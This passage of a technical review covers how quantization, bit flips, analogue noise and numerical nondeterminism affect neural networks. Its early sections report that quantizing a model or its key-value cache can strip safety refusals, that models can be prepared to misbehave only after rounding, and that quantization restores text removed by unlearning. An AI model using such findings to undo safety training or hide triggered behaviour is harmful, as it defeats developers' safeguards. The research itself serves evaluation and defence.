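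In Kaya's tests, 8-bit quantization changed the labels of 3% to 10% of replies but did not significantly change the overall rates. A few changed refusals are therefore weak evidence that quantization has damaged a model.

Quantization can also raise or lower how often a model refuses harmless requests. In *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026), the average refusal rate across all models on 250 harmless prompts was 18.6% at 16 bits and 19.1% at 4 bits. But at 4 bits the rate rose by 22.4 points for Qwen2.5-0.5B and fell by 15.2 points for Qwen2.5-1.5B. No model's refusal rate changed significantly at 8 bits.

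Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025) found in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* that no single method was best at 4 bits, but that vector quantization, which rounds groups of weights together, did best at 2 bits. Ferrara found that quantized models still refused openly harmful requests but gave biased answers to open-ended questions more often, and attributed the difference to the wider margins behind the refusals.

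Compressing only the key-value cache can also weaken refusals. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026) kept the weights of eleven models at 16 bits, lowered the cache's precision, and counted how many of each model's refusals turned into compliance (*Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*).

| Model | Refusals lost |
|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 90.3% at 4 bits, with the collapse beginning at 6 |
| Mistral-7B | 15.2% at 4 bits |
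| Llama-3.1 | 1.7% at 3 bits, 58.1% at 2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.8% at 3 bits, 91.8% at 2 |

Mistral-7B's perplexity rose by only 3% at 4 bits, so an ordinary quality check would have missed its loss of refusals. Qwen's loss of refusals was easy to spot because its perplexity had already risen 1,803-fold at 6 bits. In some formats, 8 bits can also be too few. With one of the 8-bit floating-point caches in vLLM, Qwen lost 30.3% of its refusals, compared with 0.2% in a simulation with 8-bit integers.

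Xu and colleagues attribute the losses to outliers in the cache, which make a shared step size too coarse for channels with smaller values. In some models, those channels carry much of the information that leads to a refusal. Giving each channel its own step size helped these models more than it helped models whose outlier channels carried that information.

Someone can also deliberately prepare a model so that unwanted behaviour appears only after rounding, as Kaya notes from earlier research.

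### Erased information that returns

Developers sometimes need to remove private or copyrighted text from a trained model. Retraining without the text takes a lot of computation, so unlearning methods slightly adjust the existing weights to make the model worse at reproducing the text without harming its other abilities. Quantization can undo these small adjustments when it rounds the weights.

If unlearning lowers a weight from 0.30 to 0.29, both values round to 2/7, or about 0.286, on a 4-bit grid with a step size of 1/7, and the adjustment disappears. On an 8-bit grid with a step size of 1/127, 0.30 rounds to 38/127 and 0.29 rounds to 37/127, so most of the adjustment survives. If every adjustment disappeared, the 4-bit copy of the unlearned model would be identical to a 4-bit copy of the original and would still contain the text that unlearning was meant to remove.

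Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, tested six unlearning methods on news articles and the Harry Potter novels. The table shows results on the novels for one method, which trains the model to make the text less likely, with a penalty that keeps its answers on related material close to the original model's. The score, from 0 to 100, measures how closely the model's continuation of a passage matches the real one.

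| Model | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the novels | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| After unlearning | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| Trained without the novels | 14.3 | – | 13.6 |

A model trained to forget a set of novels showed no more knowledge of them than one that had never seen them, until rounding its weights to 4 bits restored most of the text. Zhang and colleagues report that, across unlearning methods that preserve a model's other abilities, models retained 21% of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83% at 4 bits. GPTQ and AWQ restored about as much as nearest rounding. The 4-bit percentages appear to be measured against the original model quantized to 4 bits, which had itself lost some of the text, so they slightly overstate the recovery relative to the unquantized original.

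A weight can change by less than a step and still affect the 4-bit model, although Zhang and colleagues write that it cannot. As in the earlier calculation for disturbances to activations, a change of 0.01 would make about 7% of randomly placed weights jump a whole step, so the average change after rounding would still be 0.01. The loss of small adjustments in rounding may therefore not be the whole explanation.

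*Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) offers another explanation, tracing the failure to a few directions in which even small weight changes bring the erased text back. If so, rounding noise can push a model out of the narrow region where the text stays forgotten, whether or not the weight changes made during unlearning survive. The two explanations are compatible, and both imply that unlearning is more likely to fail at 4 bits than at 8.

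Larger adjustments survive rounding better but can do more harm. When Zhang and colleagues used the same unlearning method without the penalty, the text did not return at 4 bits, but the model also lost all measured knowledge of the related material it was meant to keep.

Newer results suggest that this tradeoff is less severe than it first seemed. At 4 bits, a model unlearned with the method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) scored 0.87 on the novels, compared with 94.02 for the model without unlearning. On the news articles, the scores were 5.79 and 46.40. The unlearned model's score on the news articles was 4.69 points lower before quantization, so some information returned.

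## Memory faults and noisy hardware

Quantization leaves fixed rounding errors in a model's weights, and hardware can add other errors. Radiation or low voltage can flip bits in memory, and analogue circuits can introduce noise. The number format largely determines how much damage a flipped bit does.

### One flipped bit

A 32-bit floating-point number has one sign bit, eight exponent bits that set its scale and 23 fraction bits that set its precise value. The exponent bits of the weight 0.5 are 01111110. If the first of these flips, the weight becomes 2¹²⁷, or about 1.7 × 10³⁸, and overwhelms the layer's other weights. As an 8-bit integer with a step size of 1/127, the same weight is stored as 64. If its sign bit flips, it becomes −64, or about −0.50, which is wrong but still within the normal range of weights. The table shows the most harmful bit flip for a weight of 0.5 in five formats.

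| Format | Value after the worst bit flip | Chance that a random bit flip hits this bit |
|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 1.7 × 10³⁸ | 1 in 32 |
| BF16 | 1.7 × 10³⁸ | 1 in 16 |
| FP16 | 32,768 | 1 in 16 |
| 8-bit integer | −0.50 | 1 in 8 |
| 4-bit integer | −0.57 | 1 in 4 |

BF16 has as many exponent bits as FP32 but half as many bits in total, so a random bit flip is twice as likely to hit the highest exponent bit, where it can do the most damage. FP16 has only five exponent bits, which limits how much a flip can change a value.

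An integer weight with fewer bits has fewer places for an error to occur, but each error is a larger share of the range. Flipping bit j, counting from zero, changes the integer by 2^j steps. If every bit flips with a small probability p, the expected squared change in a weight is

    p · s² · (1 + 4 + 16 + … + 4^(b−1)) = p · s² · (4^b − 1) / 3

If each bit of a weight between −1 and 1 flips with probability p, the expected squared error in the weight is 1.35p at 8 bits, 1.73p at 4 bits and 5p at 2 bits. Going from 8 to 4 bits halves the number of bits that can flip but raises the expected squared error by 28%. If 1% of bits flip, this error is about 2,600 times the variance of the rounding error at 8 bits and about 10 times at 4 bits.

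### Memory at low voltage

A bit error rate of 1% is realistic if a chip designer accepts errors to save energy. The power a memory chip uses falls with the square of its voltage, but below a certain voltage its cells start to fail, and the error rate rises exponentially as the voltage drops further. Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues (2020), in *Bit Error Robustness for Energy-Efficient DNN Accelerators*, estimate that tolerating 1% wrong bits would cut the energy per memory access by about 30%. *Implementing Binary Transformers with Approximate Memories* (2026) cites a larger measured saving of 56%, at which the error rate can exceed 10%.

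Error-correcting codes, which store extra bits to repair errors, help little when 1% of bits are wrong. The common kind repairs one wrong bit per 64-bit word, and at that rate 13.5% of words contain two or more.

Stutz and colleagues trained a network with 5.5 million weights on CIFAR-10 with quantization-aware training, then flipped random bits in the stored weights. At 8 bits per weight, a bit error rate of 1% means about 440,000 flipped bits. They repeated each test with 50 random error patterns. The table shows the percentage of test images that 8-bit networks misclassified.

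| Number format | No bit errors | 0.05% of bits wrong | 0.5% of bits wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step size for the whole network | 4.63 | 86.01 | 90.71 |
| One step size per layer | 4.36 | 5.51 | 24.76 |
| The same, with an asymmetric range | 4.36 | 6.47 | 40.78 |
| The same, with unsigned integers | 4.42 | 6.97 | 17.00 |
| The same, with rounding to nearest instead of truncation | 4.32 | 5.10 | 11.28 |

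All five formats were about equally accurate without bit errors. With bit errors, a single step size for the whole network did worst, because the largest weight in the network sets the range for every layer, and a bit flip in any layer can then change a weight by half of that range.

The benefit of unsigned integers is harder to explain. Stutz and colleagues argue that the sign bit loses its meaning when the range is not centred on zero. But flipping the top bit moves a weight by half the grid in either coding, so some of the benefit may come from differences between training runs, which the 50 error patterns do not measure.

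### Training against bit errors

Stutz and colleagues then limited every weight to a narrow range during training, such as −0.1 to 0.1. They argue that this helps by creating redundancy. The training objective rewards large gaps between the output scores, and a network with small weights can only produce those gaps by using many weights together, so no single weight matters much. Smaller errors alone do not explain the benefit, because the weights shrink too, and the errors grew relative to the largest weight.

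They tested this explanation by changing the objective's target from 100% confidence to 90%, which removes the pressure for large gaps. With weights limited to ±0.15 and 1% wrong bits, the test error rose from 13.08% to 29.40%, as expected if the explanation is correct.

They also trained with random bit errors. At each step, the program computes gradients for the intact weights and for a copy with randomly flipped bits, and updates the weights using both sets of gradients. The table shows the test error in percent, with weights limited to ±0.1 in every row except the first.

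| Training | Bits per weight | No bit errors | 0.5% wrong | 1% wrong | 1.5% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best format only | 8 | 4.32 | 11.28 | 32.05 | 68.65 |
| Limited weights | 8 | 4.82 | 6.95 | 8.93 | 12.22 |
| Limited weights and bit errors | 8 | 4.90 | 6.36 | 7.41 | 8.65 |
| Limited weights | 4 | 5.29 | 7.71 | 10.62 | 15.79 |
| Limited weights and bit errors | 4 | 5.39 | 7.04 | 8.34 | 9.77 |

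Limiting the weights accounts for most of the improvement and adds almost no computation to training. Training with bit errors matters more at higher error rates and at 4 bits. The 4-bit networks did only slightly worse than the 8-bit ones, which fits the small difference in expected squared error.

Training on random bit errors also worked better than training on the errors of a particular chip. Each chip has its own pattern of weak cells, and earlier researchers had trained networks on that measured pattern. When Stutz and colleagues trained a network on one fixed pattern with 2.5% of bits wrong, it had a test error of 7.87% on that pattern. When only 1% of bits were wrong, all from the same pattern, its test error rose to 14.14%. So the network had adapted to that exact set of errors and did worse when some were absent. Networks trained on random errors had test errors between 6% and 9.4%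 on two chips with measured faults, including one whose faults ran along columns.

Stutz and colleagues estimate energy savings in memory access of about 20% at 8 bits, with a loss of less than one point of accuracy, and 30% at 4 bits, with a loss of 2.5 points. Memory access is a large part of a chip's energy use but not all of it, and the networks are small. A follow-up, *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness* (2021), extends the training to bit errors that an attacker chooses.

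### Bit flips in language models

Language models usually run on graphics processors at normal voltage, where faults are rare. Recent experiments therefore introduce one fault per answer and measure the effect on the model's score. In *Demystifying the Resilience of Large Language Model Inference*, Sun, Coalson and colleagues (2025) introduced more than 13 million faults in models of up to about 18 billion weights. They flipped one or two bits in the result of a calculation, or two bits in a stored weight. They didn't flip single bits in stored weights because error correction in modern graphics processors repairs single-bit errors in memory. On average, a fault lowered a model's score by 2.28% of its fault-free value, and the largest drop was 13.09%.

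Faults in weights did more harm than faults in calculations, because a wrong weight affects every token the model generates, whereas a wrong calculation occurs once and may not change the next token. Faults also did more harm on tasks that require a written answer than on multiple-choice tests, as rounding errors did.

Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, tested three FP16 models with 4 to 9 billion weights on 13 tasks. A single bit flip lowered average accuracy by up to 4.25 points on multiple-choice tasks and 5.01 on written ones. The effect depended heavily on which bit flipped. On a set of yes-or-no questions, one model had 62.79% accuracy when the top exponent bit flipped and between 80.46% and 92.89% when any other bit did. These figures are probably noisy, because the model's fault-free accuracy was 84.00% and a bit flip is unlikely to raise accuracy by almost nine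 points. However, the gap for the top exponent bit is too large for noise alone to explain.

Huang and colleagues found that integer formats recovered best from bit flips, followed by FP16, FP32 and BF16. This is the order one would expect from the size and frequency of the worst errors in the first table.

Another experiment used 8-bit integers for one vulnerable type of layer and FP16 for the rest. This raised accuracy on a science test from 81.76% to 83.01% when every answer had a fault, but lowered it from 85.20% to 84.39% when there were no faults. This setup improves overall accuracy only if faults hit more than about 39% of answers, far above any realistic rate. The change would make more sense for a model that a developer already plans to quantize.

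Integer formats limit the size of an error, but bit flips can still make a model collapse. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) flipped 0.03% of the bits in an 8-bit copy of OPT-125M, a language model with 125 million weights, in 500 random trials. Most trials left perplexity close to normal, but 26 raised it above 100. In some of these, the researchers found that a single flipped bit was enough to cause the collapse. An average over a few trials could miss such cases. *LM-Fix* (2025), a method for detecting bit flips, missed mainly flips in the least significant bits, which did not noticeably change perplexity.

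The formats can rank differently when faults occur during training. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) simulated permanent faults in a graphics processor training a language model and found FP8 the most resilient, followed by BF16 and then FP16. The worst FP16 runs that finished had a perplexity about 600% above normal. BF16 did worse than FP16 in tests by Huang and colleagues, but those tests used single faults in trained models, so the two rankings don't conflict.

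### Analogue circuits

An analogue processor represents a weight as a physical quantity, such as a voltage, the conductance of a memory cell or the strength of a light beam. It multiplies using the physics of the device, which could take less than a hundredth of the energy that digital hardware uses, but the results are noisy. Writing a weight into a cell leaves a small error, each reading adds another, and the stored value drifts over time. One common model of drift multiplies each weight by e^λ, where λ is a Gaussian random number. If λ is 0.1, a weight of 0.30 becomes 0.33.

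Wang, Borras and colleagues (2025), in *On Hardening DNNs against Noisy Computations*, compared quantization-aware training and training with noise added to the activations as ways to prepare a network for such noise. They tested three image classifiers on CIFAR-10, adding Gaussian noise of the same strength after every layer. They measured robustness by the midpoint noise level, the standard deviation at which accuracy falls halfway from its peak to chance. For a ten-class classifier with a peak accuracy of 87.7%, this is the noise level that lowers accuracy to about 49%.

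The table shows results for networks trained without noise. A fitted step size is chosen separately for each layer's activations, while a fixed step size is the same for all layers.

| Network | Activation step size | Peak accuracy (%) | Midpoint noise level |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, FP32 | – | 87.7 | 0.154 |
| VGG-11, 8 bits | Fitted | 87.2 | 0.024 |
| VGG-11, 8 bits | Fixed at 2 | 76.8 | 0.222 |
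| ResNet-18, FP32 | – | 87.0 | 0.495 |
| ResNet-18, 4 bits | Fitted | 86.8 | 0.281 |
| ResNet-18, 4 bits | Fixed at 8 | 86.5 | 0.665 |

Quantizing VGG-11 and ResNet-18 with fitted step sizes preserved their accuracy but made them more sensitive to noise. A large fixed step size made both networks more robust, but VGG-11 lost 10.9 points of accuracy. At slightly larger step sizes (3 for VGG-11 and 10 for ResNet-18), the accuracy of both fell to chance.

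Wang and colleagues do not establish the reason. A likely explanation is that with a step size of 8, any activation below 4 rounds to zero, so training has to make the activations large, which reduces the effect of fixed-size noise. If so, the gain may not carry over to real analogue hardware, where the voltage range limits signal size.

Training with noise improved robustness far more than quantization did. It raised the midpoint noise level from 0.154 to 2.957 for VGG-11 and from 0.494 to 3.023 for ResNet-18, while the best quantized ResNet-18 gained only about a third. Combining the two methods gave nearly the same results as noise alone, so a developer who needs a smaller model can quantize a noise-trained one without losing much robustness.

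The size of the improvement depends on a favourable setup, since the training noise always had exactly the same strength as the test noise. Each point on the curve comes from a network trained at that noise level, whereas a device whose weights drift would expose one network to changing noise. Stutz and colleagues' results with a fixed pattern of bit errors suggest that training under one condition may not protect a network under a milder one.

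### Numerical differences without a fault

A model running on healthy hardware can also give different answers to the same prompt. Floating-point addition rounds after each step, so the result depends on the order of the additions. In BF16, the numbers just above 256 are 2 apart. Adding 1 to 256 gives 256, and so does adding another 1. Adding the two 1s first and then 256 gives 258.

A server chooses the order of additions for speed. It processes several users' requests in one batch, and its kernels (the small programs that do the arithmetic) may add numbers in a different order when the batch size changes. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) describes an argument by He and others at Thinking Machines Lab that this is a common source of varying answers, because many kernels give identical results when the batch size stays the same. The numerical differences are far smaller than those from most bit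 flips, and error-correcting codes cannot remove them because they come from correct arithmetic.

Rounding differences can still change a model's answers when the margin between the two highest token scores is small. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran the same models on the same prompts in BF16 and FP16, always choosing the likeliest token. Between 49% and 100% of the outputs differed, depending on the model and test. For one small model, the median margin where the outputs diverged was about 0.00001, and in 30 of 59 cases the margin was exactly zero. For matched prompts whose outputs agreed, the median was 5.9. Exact ties are common in BF16 because it represents large numbers coarsely. Between 16 and 32 its values are 0.125 apart, so scores of 20.03 and 20.05 both become 20.

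Only 26.2% of the programs that Qwen2.5-3B wrote were identical in the two formats, but 97.6% had the same test result. On school mathematics problems, 19% of its answers changed between right and wrong. Studies that compare a quantized model with its original in a single run may therefore count some of this variation as an effect of quantization.

More precise arithmetic reduces the variation. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size, and found that the probability of the chosen token hardly varied among them in FP32.

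Tiny numerical differences between processors can produce different quantized models. *BitShare* (2026) reports that one method for quantizing Llama-2-7B to 2 bits gave a perplexity of 8.78 on one type of Nvidia processor and 10.53 on another. In one early part of the model, the statistics that guide the rounding differed by less than one part in a million, but GPTQ still assigned different 2-bit values to 0.16% of the weights there, which affected later layers. A comparison of 2-bit methods with only one run each could easily rank them wrongly.

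Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a precision mismatch in a deployed product. In December 2024, the company found that its software for Google's TPU processors sometimes dropped the most probable token when it should have chosen that token. The models computed probabilities in BF16, but the compiler had moved some operations to FP32 to save time, so two steps that had to agree on the highest probability disagreed. For example, if one step computes a maximum of 0.5003 in FP32 and another stores the same probability as 0.5 in BF16, a rule that keeps only tokens at or above the maximum will discard the most probable token.

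Anthropic's engineers first added a workaround for the precision mismatch. In late August 2025, they replaced it with new code meant to fix the mismatch itself. The new code exposed a separate compiler bug in a fast, approximate search for the most probable tokens. For some batch sizes, the search returned completely wrong results, which degraded some answers from Claude Haiku 3.5 until Anthropic reversed the change on 4 September. Its tests had missed the problem, partly because the model often recovers from isolated mistakes. Anthropic then switched to an exact search and moved some more operations to FP32, accepting a small loss of efficiency.

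## Training and repair methods for reliable quantized models

Developers can prepare a network for rounding while they train it, repair it after quantization, or adjust it while it runs. Researchers have tested many of these methods only on clean data. In tests on shifted data, extra training could often explain as much of the gain as the method itself.

### Penalising large gradients

Rounding moves a weight by at most half a step, so it does little harm if the loss barely responds to such small changes. Suppose rounding changes each weight w_i by Δ_i, and g_i is the gradient of the loss L with respect to that weight. For small changes,

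    L(w + Δ) − L(w) ≈ Σ g_i Δ_i

Each Δ_i lies between −s/2 and s/2, so no term can be larger than (s/2)·|g_i|. Adding up the terms gives

    |Σ g_i Δ_i| ≤ (s/2) · Σ |g_i| = (s/2) · ‖g‖₁

The ℓ1 norm of the gradient, ‖g‖₁, is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. The change in loss reaches the bound when every error has the same sign as its gradient. With three weights whose gradients are 0.3, −0.2 and 0.1, the norm is 0.6, so rounding changes the loss by at most 0.043 with a step size of 1/7 (4 bits) and 0.0024 with 1/127 (8 bits). A smaller norm lowers the bound at every bit-width. The bound does not cover clipping.

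Alizadeh, Behboodi and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient ℓ1 Regularization for Quantization Robustness*, added this norm to the training objective, for the weight matrices W and for the activations y:

    loss = L + λ · ( Σ ‖∂L/∂W‖₁ + Σ ‖∂L/∂y‖₁ )

The goal was a single model that a phone could run at full precision when its battery was charged and at 4 bits when it was low. The table shows the accuracy (in percent) of ResNet-18 on ImageNet, with the same number of bits for weights and activations.

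| Training | Full precision | 8 bits | 6 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 69.70 | 69.20 | 63.80 | 0.30 |
| Gradient penalty | 70.07 | 69.92 | 66.39 | 0.22 |
| Stronger gradient penalty | 64.02 | 63.76 | 61.19 | 55.32 |
| Quantization-aware at 8 bits | – | 70.06 | 60.18 | 0.13 |
| Quantization-aware at 6 bits | – | – | 69.63 | 11.34 |
| Quantization-aware at 4 bits | – | – | – | 57.50 |

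The penalty reduced the accuracy loss at 6 bits from 5.9 points to 3.7. Quantization-aware training gave higher accuracy at the bit-width used in training, but the network trained for 8 bits did worse at 6 bits than the network with the penalty. No single penalty strength worked well at every precision, because the strength that worked at 4 bits lowered full-precision accuracy by about 6 points.

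Computing the penalty requires taking the gradient of a gradient, which made each pass through the training data six to nine times slower. On ImageNet, a pass took 4 hours 45 minutes instead of 33 minutes. Alizadeh and colleagues therefore used the penalty only in the last 15 passes or in a separate fine-tuning phase. Fifteen passes at that speed take about three days on their single graphics processor.

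The bound assumes the worst possible combination of rounding errors, but ordinary errors change the loss far less. If a million weights each have a gradient of 0.0001, the bound at 4 bits is 7.1. Random errors mostly cancel, however, so the change in the loss has a standard deviation of only 0.004. This typical change depends on the ℓ2 norm of the gradient (the square root of the sum of squares), so penalising the ℓ2 norm might seem just as sensible.

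Alizadeh and colleagues compared the ℓ2 and ℓ1 penalties on a VGG-style CIFAR-10 classifier with 4-bit weights and activations. Accuracy was 11.5% with no penalty, 63.9% with the ℓ2 penalty and 86.0% with the ℓ1 penalty. Defensive Quantization's penalty, which limits how much each layer can amplify a disturbance, reached 30.9%. On ImageNet at 6 bits, however, the ℓ2 and ℓ1 networks had almost the same drop from their own full-precision accuracy, at 3.8 and 3.7 points.

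All of these tests used clean images. The comparison also uses simple post-training quantization as its baseline, and better rounding alone can recover a great deal of accuracy, as AdaRound did for ResNet-18 with 4-bit weights.

### Noise in place of rounding

A weight that flips between two grid points during quantization-aware training can end up at the wrong one. Suppose the best value for a weight is 0.30 and the step size is 1/7. The weight rounds to 2/7 (0.286), which is slightly too low, so training pushes it up. When it passes 0.357, it rounds to 3/7 (0.429), which is too high, so training pushes it back down. The weight hovers around 0.357, and if training stops while it is just above, the final error is 0.129 instead of 0.014.

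NIPQ, the method of Shin and colleagues, avoids this by adding noise during training instead of rounding:

    x̃ = x + ε · s    for values inside the range

Values outside the range are still clipped. The noise ε averages zero, so the network uses the weight's true value on average. The weight settles near 0.30 as the training steps shrink, and actual rounding then changes it to 2/7.

The noise should resemble the errors that rounding will make. In one layer of ResNet-18, Shin and colleagues found that these errors were spread evenly above 4 bits but were bell-shaped below 4 bits, probably because a very coarse grid rounds most weights to zero, which gives the errors the same bell shape as the weights. NIPQ draws its noise from a histogram of the actual errors, although evenly spread noise worked about as well.

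Noise is an imperfect substitute for rounding during training. On CIFAR-100, a noise-trained MobileNetV2 had 70.45% accuracy when Shin and colleagues switched to real rounding. Recomputing the averages that the network uses to normalise its activations raised this to 72.99%, and a few more passes of ordinary quantization-aware training raised it to 73.29%, compared with 75.04% for the full-precision network.

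Training with noise should also lead to weights around which the loss changes slowly. If the errors average zero and are evenly spread, the expected increase in the loss is

    E[L(w + Δ)] − L(w) ≈ (s²/24) · Tr(H)

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and its trace Tr(H) adds up the curvature along each weight. With a step size of 1/7, the increase is 0.85 if the trace is 1,000 and 0.085 if it is 100. Because the training loss includes this increase, training favours weights with low curvature.

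Shin and colleagues plotted the loss around 3-bit networks and found it flatter after noise training than after LSQ. The noise-trained network also kept more of its accuracy than the LSQ network when they changed the activation clipping range. This robustness could help on analogue hardware, much as training with random bit errors helps on faulty memory, but they did not test corrupted or shifted inputs.

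### Flat minima and unfamiliar domains

A minimum of the loss is flat if the loss stays low when the weights move some distance from it. The argument for flat minima is that new data move the loss surface slightly, so the trained weights are no longer exactly at its lowest point. If the loss rises by ½hd² at a distance d from the minimum, where h is the curvature, a displacement of 0.1 adds 0.5 to the loss when h is 100 and 0.005 when h is 1.

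Javed, Le and Salzmann (2024), in *QT-DoG*, argue that quantization-aware training finds flat minima on its own, because rounding disturbs the weights during training. They trained ResNet-50 on several domains, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches, and tested it on a held-out domain. After 2,000 training steps, they quantized the weights to 7 bits with LSQ. The table shows percent accuracy on the unseen domains.

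| Dataset | Full precision | 7-bit weights |
|---|---|---|
| PACS (art styles) | 84.7 | 87.8 |
| VLCS (photo collections) | 77.4 | 78.4 |
| Office-Home (household objects) | 67.5 | 68.9 |
| TerraIncognita (wildlife cameras) | 46.2 | 50.8 |
| DomainNet (six styles, 345 categories) | 41.2 | 45.1 |

The accuracy gains under distribution shift came from quantization-aware training, which includes rounding during training. Post-training quantization to 7 bits lowered accuracy on unseen PACS domains from 84.7% to 83.7%. Quantization-aware training also raised accuracy on tissue images in a benchmark of real-world shifts from 70.3% to 78.4%, but the full-precision result varied by 6.4 points between runs.

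Full-precision methods can also produce such gains. SWAD, which averages full-precision weights from different points in training, reached an average of 66.9% over the five datasets, compared with 66.2% for the 7-bit network. But the 7-bit network is about a quarter of the size, and an ensemble of five such networks reached 68.4% with about the same memory as one full-precision network.

The link between flatness and reliability is less certain than the gains. Javed and colleagues themselves note that flatter minima do not always generalise better to new domains, and cite work by Andriushchenko and others from 2023. Their own measure of flatness moves the weights a fixed distance in random directions and records how much the loss rises. The result can change even when the network's predictions do not. Take a two-layer network that computes

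    output = w₂ · max(0, w₁ · x)

With both weights at 1, the output for x = 1 is 1. Changing the weights to w₁ = 10 and w₂ = 0.1 leaves the network's output unchanged for every input. But adding 0.1 to w₂ raises the output for x = 1 to 1.1 in the first version and to 2 in the second, so the second looks much sharper.

Rounding also differs from random noise because the same weight always gets the same rounding error, whereas NIPQ draws new noise at every step. Quantization-aware training therefore may not flatten the loss.

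In *Quantization Meets OOD*, Jiang, Meng and colleagues (2025) found that quantizing both the weights and activations of ResNet-50 sharpened the loss surface and reduced accuracy on unseen domains. On DomainNet, accuracy on unseen domains fell from 40.95% at full precision to 39.10% with LSQ at 8 bits. This was a larger drop than on the training domains, where accuracy fell from 62.04% to 60.97%.

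Jiang and colleagues attribute their disagreement with Javed and colleagues to the pretrained networks each group started from. Javed and colleagues used a network pretrained on ImageNet's labelled photographs, which may already contain information about the test domains, while Jiang and colleagues used one pretrained on unlabelled pictures. When Jiang and colleagues switched to an ImageNet-pretrained network, the accuracy of a 4-bit network on PACS paintings rose from 51.07% to 76.51%.

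The switch shows that the starting point matters a great deal, but determining whether quantization helps would require the full-precision accuracy from the same ImageNet start, which they do not report. The experiments also differ in that Javed and colleagues left the activations unquantized and used 7 bits. Running their method from the other starting point would test the explanation directly.

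Rounding error also does not easily explain the losses that Jiang and colleagues measured. On DomainNet, accuracy on unseen domains was 39.14% at 4 bits and 39.10% at 8 bits, although rounding errors are far smaller at 8 bits. The quantized networks had 50,000 additional training steps, which may have fitted them more closely to the training domains. On PACS, the 5-bit network lost 16 points of accuracy even on the domains it was trained on, whereas RobustMQ's 4-bit ResNet-50 lost none on clean ImageNet photographs, so the training settings were probably poorly suited to PACS.

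FQAT adds an explicit search for flat minima to training. At each step, it computes the usual gradient, uses it to move the weights a short distance, and computes a second gradient there. Combining the two gradients favours weights whose nearby values also give a low loss, but each step requires computing two gradients instead of one.

The usual gradient and the flatness gradient can push a step size in opposite directions and cancel. FQAT therefore counts how often the usual gradient of each step size changes sign. If the sign rarely changes, FQAT ignores that gradient for the next few hundred or thousand training steps and uses only the flatness gradient.

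The table shows accuracy on unseen domains, in percent, averaged over two runs.

| Dataset and bits | Full precision | LSQ | LSQ and flatness | FQAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet, 8 bits | 40.95 | 39.10 | 41.10 | 41.27 |
| DomainNet, 4 bits | 40.95 | 39.14 | 40.07 | 40.60 |
| PACS, 4 bits | 85.29 | 57.40 | 55.66 | 59.42 |
| Office-Home, 3 bits | 60.31 | 38.15 | 39.98 | 41.30 |

On DomainNet, the flatness search recovered most or all of the loss, but on the other two datasets it recovered only 2 to 3 of the more than 20 points lost. Jiang and colleagues note that the 8-bit FQAT network beat the full-precision network on DomainNet, but the full-precision network did not use the flatness search, which might have improved it too.

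### A small repair after quantization

*Recti-Q* leaves the quantized network unchanged and trains a small addition to its last layer. That layer multiplies a list of d features u by a matrix W_q to get one score per class. The addition, called an adapter, contributes a correction through two narrow matrices:

    scores = W_q · u + (α/r) · B · A · u

Matrix A reduces the d features to r numbers, and matrix B turns those into C class scores. B starts at zero, so the adapter does not change the network's outputs when training begins. The adapter has r·(d + C) weights. With r = 64 and the 384 features of DeiT-S, that is about 25,000 weights (0.10 megabytes) for the seven PACS classes and 89,000 (0.34 megabytes) for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The 4-bit DeiT-S takes about 26 megabytes.

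For ImageNet, training used 5% of the labelled training photographs and no corrupted ones. The table shows accuracy in percent for models with 4-bit weights. The ImageNet corruptions are at the highest severity.

| Model and test | Full precision | 4 bits | 4 bits with adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-S, contrast | 39.46 | 33.84 | 36.52 |
| DeiT-S, Gaussian noise | 33.18 | 28.88 | 29.30 |
| DeiT-S, shot noise | 30.36 | 26.30 | 26.67 |
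| DeiT-S, impulse noise | 32.82 | 28.92 | 29.19 |
| DeiT-S, PACS sketches | 68.59 | 64.57 | 65.74 |
| DeiT-S, PACS paintings | 88.38 | 87.21 | 88.28 |
| DeiT-Tiny, PACS cartoons | 73.08 | 71.72 | 73.34 |
| DeiT-Tiny, PACS paintings | 74.90 | 73.63 | 75.15 |

For the contrast corruption, the adapter recovered 2.68 of the 5.62 points lost, or almost half. For the three kinds of noise, it recovered less than a tenth. Quantization did the most damage under noise, so the table gives no average over all corruptions.

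The PACS gains are probably overstated. The researchers tried three settings for how closely the adapter imitates the full-precision model, and in all four PACS cases they reported the one that scored best on the test images. Without any imitation, the gain on sketches was 0.08 points instead of 1.17. PACS also has only about 2,500 images per style, so a one-point gain is roughly 25 images.

The adapter may also do something other than repair rounding errors. For PACS, the original last layer has only 2,688 weights (384 × 7), so an adapter with 25,000 weights can replace it completely, and training the adapter is equivalent to retraining that layer. On ResNet-50, whose file hardly shrank when quantized, the adapter raised accuracy under impulse noise from 19.68% to 27.04%, well above the full-precision model's 19.83%. Testing a full-precision network with the same adapter would show how much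 of the gain comes from retraining alone.

The adapter can't restore information that the earlier layers have lost. With 3-bit weights, it raised DeiT-S's average accuracy on the four corruptions from 12.1% to 14.2%, compared with 34.0% at full precision. With 2-bit weights, the network's accuracy was 4.6% on clean photographs, and the adapter raised its accuracy on corrupted ones by 0.1 points.

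### Adjusting a model while it runs

The methods so far are applied before the model is deployed. A device that encounters fog could also adapt its model to it, but its images are unlabeled and it may have little memory. Updating the weights by gradient descent is difficult on such a device because it requires a high-precision copy of them, which for DeiT-S takes up 83 megabytes instead of 26.

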